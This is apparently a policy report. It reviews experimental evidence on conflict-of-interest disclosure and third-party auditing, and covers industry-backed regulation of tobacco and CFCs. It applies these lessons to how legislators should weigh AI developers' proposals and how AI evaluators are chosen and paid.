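The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are to disclose it or to have an outsider check the work. Researchers have tested both in experiments, choosing at random who must disclose an interest or which factories get a more independent auditor. Random assignment lets them tell whether a remedy caused an outcome or merely coincided with it, which they cannot learn from the histories of a few AI companies. But the participants were mostly students, members of the public, doctors and factories, and none of them was deciding how to regulate AI.

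### Advice that gets worse after disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people benefit from learning that their adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The researchers paid 147 students to play one of two roles. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for the estimator.

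In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of these groups disclosed this to the estimator. The six jars contained $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Secret conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
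| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict suggested $4 more when they had to disclose it. Estimators became somewhat warier, but their guesses differed from the advice by only about $2.50 more, and chance could explain that change. Their errors increased, and their pay fell by about a fifth, although the fall in pay was not quite statistically significant.

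Students tended to undervalue the jars even with honest advice, so inflated advice pulled the average guess towards the truth, and a student who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators got detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394.

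Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. The harm to the people they advise is less certain. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reported that estimators in the original experiment earned less when they knew about the conflict. But FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, quotes Sah as finding "little or no support" for effects on advisees and as saying that the original study also found little.

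Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel that misleading someone is fairer after a warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. Loewenstein and colleagues describe follow-up studies that support both explanations, though the evidence for moral licensing is better. People judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure. When advisers changed their advice because of disclosure, many made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased for fear of losing credibility.

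Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States and suggested answers that were 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever supplied the suggestions wanted to push their answers in that direction. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no measurable difference. A legislator may similarly start from a revenue threshold in a developer's draft bill and adjust it too little, even while knowing who wrote the bill.

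Disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In one experiment, people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would gain only if the person picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended that game, 52 percent of people complied if the adviser's interest was kept secret, compared with 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it, even though people reported less trust in the advice after disclosure. In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) attribute this to people feeling obliged to help the adviser. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people also worry that refusing would imply that the adviser is corrupt. People complied less often when someone else disclosed the conflict, when they could choose in private, or when they had time to think.

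Officials probably feel less of this embarrassment than patients or students do, because turning down lobbyists is part of their job. But an official who depends on a developer for information may not want to offend it. A simple precaution would be to make the decision some days after the developer's presentation, without its staff in the room.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, began by confirming that it backfires when they cannot. In 97 pairs, an adviser advised another person on how many dots in a large grid were filled, and earned more if that person guessed too high. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when their interest was secret and by 92 when they had to disclose it.

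In a second experiment with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Sixty-three percent accepted the conflict when it would remain secret, but only 33 percent did when they would have to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within 10 dots of the right number rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a third experiment with 248 advisers, voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, as long as the other person learned when an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing.

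An AI developer cannot avoid its main conflict of interest, because it sells the product the rules would govern. But an evaluator can turn down consulting work from the company it tests, and a government adviser can sell shares. These experiments therefore give more reason to expect disclosure rules to work well for evaluators, academics and officials than for developers.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Corporate lobbying is closer to the second setting, but a developer's safety researchers may be closer to the first, since many of them see protecting the public as their job.

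Not all experiments find that disclosure backfires. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisers also did not regard deception as more acceptable after disclosing. In response to experiments more favourable to disclosure, Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain helped to start the debate, so this reply is not neutral, but the point is important for AI because a developer who sincerely believes in a convenient remedy shows no sign of lying.

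Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped listeners discount advice properly only when they knew which adviser had a conflict, the biased advice was plainly biased, and both opinions arrived together. A legislative committee can meet most of these conditions by hearing an independent expert at the same session as a developer, but it cannot make the bias obvious.

AI policy also differs from these experiments because legislators already know that Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, whereas the students did not know how their advisers earned money until someone told them. A general statement of interest would therefore tell legislators little. Disclosing what each version of a bill would cost the company would be more useful, but no experiment described here tested disclosure that specific. Legislators also have staff and hear from rival lobbyists, which should help them. However,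 they may never find out which rule would have been best, while the estimators could eventually learn what was in the jar.

### Readers who discount too much

Experiments on doctors suggest that listeners can also be too suspicious of interested sources, so making them more suspicious is not always the solution. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues asked 269 American physicians to judge summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each physician read three summaries, which differed in the quality of the trial's methods. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, and one named no funder.

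The physicians could tell good methods from bad ones. But whether a trial was rigorous or weak, they found it less credible and were less willing to act on it if a company had funded it. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had.

The physicians' distrust may have been justified. Readers cannot tell from a summary whether a company hid unfavourable data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company-funded research, readers should trust that research less even when the visible methods are identical, for the same reason that a self-interested recommendation deserves less weight under Bayes' rule. The experiment does not show how much less they should trust it, so it cannot show that the physicians were too distrustful.

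The physicians' reaction may also have been stronger than it would be in practice. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), they knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how credible they thought a study was. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

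Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest can lose trust even when their advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied this loss of trust, which they called a "disclosure penalty", in six experiments with 1,766 participants in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*. If the same happens in AI, disclosure may lead people to give a developer's good proposal less weight than it deserves. That would be bad for the public as well as the developer, particularly when nobody else has the information to propose the rule.

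Physicians are more like readers of AI safety research than like legislators, because physicians and those readers can inspect a study's methods. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* recommends inspecting methods in medicine, along with healthy scepticism. An essay recommending one law over another usually has no methods section, so it is reasonable to discount its conclusions more heavily.

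Kesselheim and colleagues wanted companies to publish their trial protocols and data and let independent reviewers check the outcomes. AI developers could likewise announce which safety tests they will run before running them, then publish all the results. Readers could then rely less on guessing whether the company is honest.

### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best experimental evidence on auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly assigned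 about half the plants to the new system and left the others in the old one.

Under the old system, auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. No auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that should have cost around $800, which suggests that many auditors did not take all the measurements. Both plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for as little as $200 to $300.

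The researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
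- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors had reported most plants as just under the limit, so that they passed without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent.

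Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The same people apparently behaved differently when their incentives changed, so the new system probably did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is moderate compared with the differences between plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the gap to 0.11. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

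The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power only when pollution was many times the limit, so plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

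The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Higher pay without checks, for example, could just increase a dishonest auditor's profit. They also warn that the results might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

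### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Most proposals for AI audits would let developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat factories did under the old system. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that developers would typically choose and pay their licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, California's failed SB 813 and a pilot scheme in Connecticut. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have allowed the same arrangement without requiring verifiers to be licensed.

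SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, and certification in Connecticut would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The more legal protection a certificate gives, the more a developer gains by finding a verifier who will grant it easily.

Fathom, a non-profit, wrote model legislation for a system of licensed verifiers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* defends the system by arguing that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standards would be separate. But the factory, the auditor and the regulator were also separate in Gujarat, and the auditor could lose its licence. The experiment suggests that licensing does little if nobody regularly checks the auditor's work and the client can switch to another auditor.

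In Fortune (2026), Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, use company accounts as an example of independent checking. They write that companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. That is true, but companies choose and pay the accountants who decide. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the client hired the auditor directly.

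Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would remove the reward for leniency. Suppose a lenient report would win an evaluator $5 million of future work from the same developer. If officials rechecked one report in five and always caught a lenient one, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make leniency unprofitable, and that might be more than the evaluator owns. If the evaluator had no influence over its next assignment, a lenient report would not earn it the $5 million, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

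Anthropic's public framework lists both random assignment and pooled funding as options. A practical objection is that few organisations can test a frontier model well, and learning how a developer's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in industries like this. Developers could also reasonably object to giving trade secrets to an organisation they did not choose, so a public body would have to check each evaluator's security and exclude those with ties to competitors.

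Whether a pooled fee works depends on who controls the pool. If developers ran it together, they could favour evaluators who were easy on all of them. If the government ran it, an administration could send the harshest evaluators to a company it disliked. Random assignment limits that power, but only if officials cannot tamper with the list of eligible evaluators.

Developers also have influence over evaluators that does not depend on fees. Evaluators need access to unreleased models, internal records and computing power, and a developer can give less of these to an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. In Gujarat, by contrast, anyone with the right equipment could measure a chimney's emissions. A reform that pooled evaluators' fees but left access to the developer's discretion would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

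Checking AI evaluators would also be harder than checking the Gujarat auditors because a second team testing a model for dangerous abilities might honestly reach a different result if it wrote better instructions or spent more time. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same place with the same method. If evaluators' pay depended on agreement between the two teams, they would have a reason to stick to standard tests and avoid the unusual ones most likely to reveal something new. Officials could instead check whether an evaluator had run the tests it reported and recorded the results correctly. This would catch fabrication, the main problem in Gujarat, but not a lazy choice of tests.

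AI evaluators are probably more honest to begin with than the cheapest auditors in Gujarat. Many joined the field because they worry about AI, and a false report could ruin a small organisation's reputation. Evaluators may therefore have less room for improvement than the factory auditors did. But concern for reputation protects less against false reports when a developer can hire a less scrupulous evaluator instead.

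Philanthropy is another source of money. Fortune (2026) listed the funders of AVERI, the AI auditing organisation founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. They include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Their interests differ from those of a client buying a certificate, but some could gain if audits became compulsory. AVERI does not plan to perform audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* argues that someone must still find a way to make audits affordable and to fund them independently of the audited companies.

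Even an accurate audit may change little if nobody can act on it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they faced closure. A law that required honest testing of AI models but gave no authority the power to stop a dangerous one would lack a comparable threat, although publicity and lawsuits might partly replace it.

### Insurers instead of auditors

The Institute for Law and AI's essay proposes a different way to change the incentives: make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay for the damage if it missed a danger, whereas an auditor may lose only its reputation or licence. The insurer would therefore have a reason to investigate carefully, charge risky developers more and hire a strict evaluator.

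The developer would still choose and pay its insurer. Insurers compete for customers, so one might charge too little for a risk that would probably not materialise for years. But unlike an auditor, the insurer would have its own money at stake. A rich developer might also prefer paying a higher premium to making its model safer, so the insurer would need the right to refuse cover.

The most serious objection to mandatory insurance is that an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage in a year, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected share is only $10 million. The insurer would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Mandatory insurance is therefore better suited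 to accidents that insurers can afford than to the catastrophes that frontier developers warn about.

Insurers also seem reluctant to take on the job. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of AI exclusions in insurance policies. Insurers lack data on the frequency and size of losses from AI, and one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. A backstop might persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would move the largest losses to the government or the whole industry, which would weaken each insurer's reason to prevent them.

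Insurance also depends on courts holding developers liable. If victims cannot prove that a particular model caused their losses, or if a law shields the developer, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to demand better testing. A legislature that required insurance would therefore undermine that requirement if it also gave developers broad immunity.

CSIS recommends licensed verification organisations as well as insurance, and the two could work together. If the insurer chose the evaluator, the developer could no longer choose a lenient one, and the insurer would want an accurate report on any loss it might have to cover. A public body would still need to appoint its own evaluators for losses above the policy limit.

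## Industry-funded research and industry-backed laws in other sectors

Kesselheim's experiment showed that physicians distrust company-funded drug trials, but not how much distrust those trials deserve. Medical researchers have tried to measure that by comparing company-funded trials with others. In older industries, some companies also backed regulation of their own products long enough ago that people can now judge the results.

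### Drug trials that favour the sponsor

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pools 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a product found that it worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored studies would too.

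In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. The review itself is more cautious, rating the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions. It also has too little data to determine whether sponsored studies play down harms.

On standard quality checks, sponsored trials were about as likely as other trials to assign patients properly at random, keep track of them and report all the planned outcomes. They did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). The bias therefore probably enters at points that the checks do not cover. Bero and colleagues list the framing of the question, the design of the study, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company could run a trial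 that passes every check but gives a competitor's drug at too low a dose. Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored papers than in other papers.

Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, and companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. That could innocently explain part of the gap, but not why conclusions match results less well in company-funded trials than in others.

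The review's searches ended in 2015, but newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Of the trials funded only by industry, 92 percent favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because successful trials are cited more often. Trials with a public protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as those without one. Publishing test plans in advance, as Kesselheim and colleagues recommended, may help readers spot biased studies without making them rarer.

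An AI developer's safety research could likewise pass every check of its methods and still mislead if the company studied only the safeguards it wanted to use. Readers can partly protect themselves by reading the results before the conclusions. The drug figures don't justify ignoring company research altogether, since the ratio would be far higher than 1.27 if sponsors simply bought the answer.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

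Philip Morris, which had about half of the US cigarette market, spent much of the 2000s asking Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. It had opposed the agency's own attempt in 1996, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000. The company denied changing its mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. The 1996 rule treated cigarettes as medical devices, which must be safe and effective, so Philip Morris argued that it would have forced the FDA to ban them. The company wanted a separate law that kept cigarettes legal. Congress passed one in June 2009, by 307 votes to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate, according to CSP Daily News.

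Litigation has since made millions of pages of the tobacco industry's internal documents public, and they reveal other motives for Philip Morris's support of FDA regulation. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, describe an 11-year plan, begun in 1996, to restore the company's reputation, political influence and ability to recruit. They also quote a 1998 legal paper describing an arrangement in which the government would keep adults informed of the inherent risks of smoking and adults would accept them. They infer that Philip Morris hoped to shift legal liability away from itself. SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* quotes a memo predicting that other tobacco companies would oppose the law, which would give Philip Morris "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors".

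The company also had evidence that regulation might make its product look safer. According to UCSF (2005), 63 percent of the public in the company's own market research thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Congress later tried to prevent this by barring manufacturers from suggesting to consumers that the FDA endorsed their products.

Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-known brand (Oneindia (2007)). R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38 percent of the market, feared that advertising limits would freeze market shares because smokers would stay with the brands they already knew. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called it the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed in decades. Small manufacturers worried about compliance costs that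 Philip Morris could absorb more easily (The Washington Times (2009)). The law also let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without FDA approval, but required approval for most new ones.

These complaints closely match the theory of raising rivals' costs, and Glantz and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in cigarettes, agree with part of them. They write that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it. But the rivals' losses do not show that the public lost, since fewer advertisements for Camel may hurt Reynolds but benefit teenagers.

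Philip Morris influenced the law's terms as well. The law banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that many people saw the exemption as a concession to win the company's support. More than three-quarters of African American smokers smoked menthol cigarettes, and seven former US health secretaries asked Congress to include menthol in the ban.

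The company lost on a point that may matter more, which was whether the FDA could change cigarettes so much that adult smokers would no longer accept them. The industry had wanted to prevent this, and some earlier bills included that limit, but the 2009 law did not. It barred the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero, but allowed large reductions. By 2025 the FDA had proposed cutting nicotine to minimally addictive or non-addictive levels, and 77 organisations supported the proposal in comments listed by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

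The 2009 tobacco law has had mixed results. It ended "light" and "mild" labels, restricted marketing to young people and gave the FDA a basis for regulating e-cigarettes from 2016. However, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's first set of picture warnings in 2012, the nicotine limit was still only a proposal 16 years after the law passed, and the FDA's tobacco centre had deep staff cuts in 2025. Americans have continued to give up smoking since the law passed, but they were already doing so before it passed, and taxes and e-cigarettes also contributed.

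Glantz and colleagues thought that health groups had settled for too little, as they had before. In 1965 Congress required warnings on cigarette packets and in return barred states from regulating cigarette advertising. The warnings then helped the companies defend themselves in lawsuits brought by sick smokers. In 1970 health groups and the industry agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. The deal also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry, which had influenced viewers more than the advertisements did.

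Their objection to the timing of the 2009 law is relevant to AI. The law's supporters had negotiated its main terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to control Washington for a long time, and did not renegotiate them after the 2008 election. Anthropic wrote its draft bill while Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, so the bill's terms could become outdated in the same way. But waiting for a better bill can do harm, as it did with tobacco, which was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year while Congress debated.

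### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that the products supported 200,000 American jobs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont kept resisting new limits until 1986, when it announced that it would support an international cap.

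By then DuPont had commercial reasons to want restrictions on CFCs. Consumers and regulators had turned against CFCs in American spray cans in the 1970s, which left manufacturers with too many factories and weak prices. DuPont had identified substitutes but expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would switch unless governments restricted the old chemicals. Profit margins on the substitutes were likely to be higher because few companies could make them. A DuPont manager later said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*).

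People still disagree about how much this explains. In testimony to Congress in 2007, DuPont described itself as responding to rapid advances in the science. Smith (1998) attributes its policy to changing facts and a focus on shareholder value. A Greenpeace critique, *Du Pont*, argues that the company always intended to control the market for replacements. Some observers suspect that expiring patents played a part, though DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe.

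The availability of substitutes cannot fully explain why DuPont came to support a treaty limiting CFCs, because the company had identified some by the late 1970s, when CFCs were already earning little. It still helped organise opposition to new limits in 1980, and it stopped funding research on alternatives when scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation. After British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, DuPont's own researchers found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and its officials came to expect strict American rules. A treaty that also bound European competitors was better for DuPont than American rules alone.

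DuPont's scientific explanation for abandoning CFCs is also incomplete. The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted 10. In 1987 it backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000, but maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts. The following March, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe's account suggests that such a discussion was unnecessary because the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years.

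The Montreal Protocol worked. Governments strengthened it in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and scientists have since found that the ozone layer is healing (INSEAD, 2026). The treaty also favoured large chemical companies over small producers, especially those in developing countries, which could not make CFC substitutes. The case illustrates Salop and colleagues' point that a rule can both benefit the public and enrich producers.

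DuPont's advice was less reliable on what should replace CFCs. It planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone, and warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready for every use. Electronics manufacturers soon began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont reasonably argued that some users would keep using CFCs for longer without HCFCs. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed the windfall profits that producers made from scarce CFCs. DuPont gained less from a policy it had supported, but the phase-out continued.

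A legislator in 1990 could have agreed with DuPont that CFCs were dangerous and should be phased out while doubting its advice about HCFCs. Philip Morris's support for the tobacco law was a good reason to examine the menthol exemption, but it did not make smoking less deadly or the marketing limits less useful. Neither case shows how often companies back good laws, because people remember the ozone treaty partly for its success, and a company's support for a useless rule rarely becomes well known.

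### The evidence companies give to regulators

Studies of public consultations on tobacco and food have found that companies and their allies rely heavily on evidence from sources with a financial interest. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (2017), by Hemmerich and colleagues, examined comments on whether to restrict flavoured e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to cite sources that were not peer-reviewed and had conflicts of interest. This comparison does not isolate the industry's own comments.

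In 2012, four tobacco companies told the British government that plain cigarette packets would hurt the economy and encourage smuggling. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, obtained 74 of the sources the companies cited and found that 35 had financial links to the industry. None of the 35 had been published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the companies did not disclose the link in 32 cases. One company cited a shopkeepers' alliance without mentioning that tobacco companies, including itself, funded it.

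The industry's sources were also more relevant, with 32 of the 35 dealing with packaging, compared with 9 of the 38 independent sources. This shows how an interested party can fill a gap in the evidence by commissioning a report on the exact question officials are asking. Independent researchers had not necessarily neglected the subject, though, because the companies chose what to cite.

The food industry has a similar record at the World Health Organization. In *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) examined 26 submissions that food and drink trade associations made to WHO consultations between 2016 and 2018. The associations made 114 factual claims against regulation or in favour of alternatives such as self-regulation. They cited identifiable evidence for 56 of these claims, drawing on 39 sources, two-thirds of which had links to the industry.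 Only six claims used research that was both independent and peer-reviewed, and the researchers judged that none of the six represented it correctly.

Lauber and colleagues did not examine submissions from health groups, so their study cannot show whether food companies use evidence worse than other campaigners do. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, a study of e-cigarette rules in New Zealand, also acknowledges that publication in a journal is only a rough sign of quality. Tran and colleagues found that businesses in AI consultations cited less evidence than most other groups but were not reliably more likely to cite themselves.

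The tobacco and food studies mostly concern companies trying to stop a rule. They give good reason to check who funded a source when an AI company says that regulation will stifle innovation. They are weaker evidence about a developer that asks for a rule, because it may want officials to take the danger seriously, which would give it less reason to cast doubt on independent research about that danger.

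### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

AI companies influence policy with techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which summarises the AI Accountability Lab's research. The comparison is a reason for caution about voluntary commitments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements did not work. The companies promoted these agreements to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. Nobody has published a comparable document from an AI developer, but tobacco companies' documents became public only after years of litigation.

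Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas some AI developers publicly warn about the dangers of theirs. In May 2009 a US appeals court found that tobacco companies had knowingly made false statements about smoking. Anthropic and OpenAI have described the possibility of a catastrophe to the United Nations, so they can hardly be hiding it, although they could still be hiding particular test results.

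The contrast is weaker for Philip Morris in the years when it sought regulation. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that the company admitted in 2000 that nicotine is addictive, before any other major tobacco company did. A company can therefore stop denying a danger and still propose a remedy that suits its interests. Admitting the danger may even help a tobacco company in court, because it can argue that smokers who knew the risk accepted it. That defence would be much less useful to an AI developer, since many victims of a large accident would never have used its product.

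Regulators also had far more independent science on tobacco than they have on AI. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and officials did not need cigarette companies to confirm it. Tran and colleagues point out that no single body is positioned to form an expert consensus on AI, and the systems improve faster than researchers can gather evidence of their effects. The public loses little by excluding tobacco companies from a scientific committee but would lose more by excluding AI developers, since they hold most of the technical knowledge.

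How quickly a product changes affects which features of a law matter most. Thirteen years passed between the FDA's first tobacco rule and the 2009 law, and the same number between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol. Cigarettes and CFCs changed little in that time, so the remedies still fitted the products when they arrived. A rule for today's AI models could be out of date within a year or two. An exemption for existing products was valuable to Philip Morris, but it would soon be of little use to an AI developer, whose customers would have moved on to newer models. A ban on updating the rules would be more valuable. The FDA could propose a nicotine limit in the 2020s because Congress had let it set new standards without further legislation. Anthropic's leaked draft would have denied the Commerce Department that power.

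## How regulators and analysts can weigh developers' proposals

Governments have tried to limit a company's influence over the rules it will have to follow by excluding it, seating it alongside its critics, or hiring enough experts of their own to argue with it. Each method has drawbacks, and in AI the main one is usually the loss of knowledge that only developers have.

### Excluding the industry

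The strictest rules apply to tobacco. According to Ralston, Bialous and Collin in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (2022), the tobacco convention of the World Health Organization (WHO) is the only international health treaty explicitly intended to manage the risks posed by a particular industry. Its Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which member governments adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public if possible. They should refuse voluntary codes offered in place of law, and any bill that the industry drafted or helped to draft. Nobody employed by a tobacco company should sit on a body that sets health policy.

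Under equivalent rules for AI, congressional offices would have had to refuse Anthropic's draft bill, and the White House could not have accepted the companies' pledges in September 2026. But the tobacco guidelines are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. That premise holds for tobacco because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended. An AI developer's interests only partly conflict with the public's, because its customers also want a safe product.

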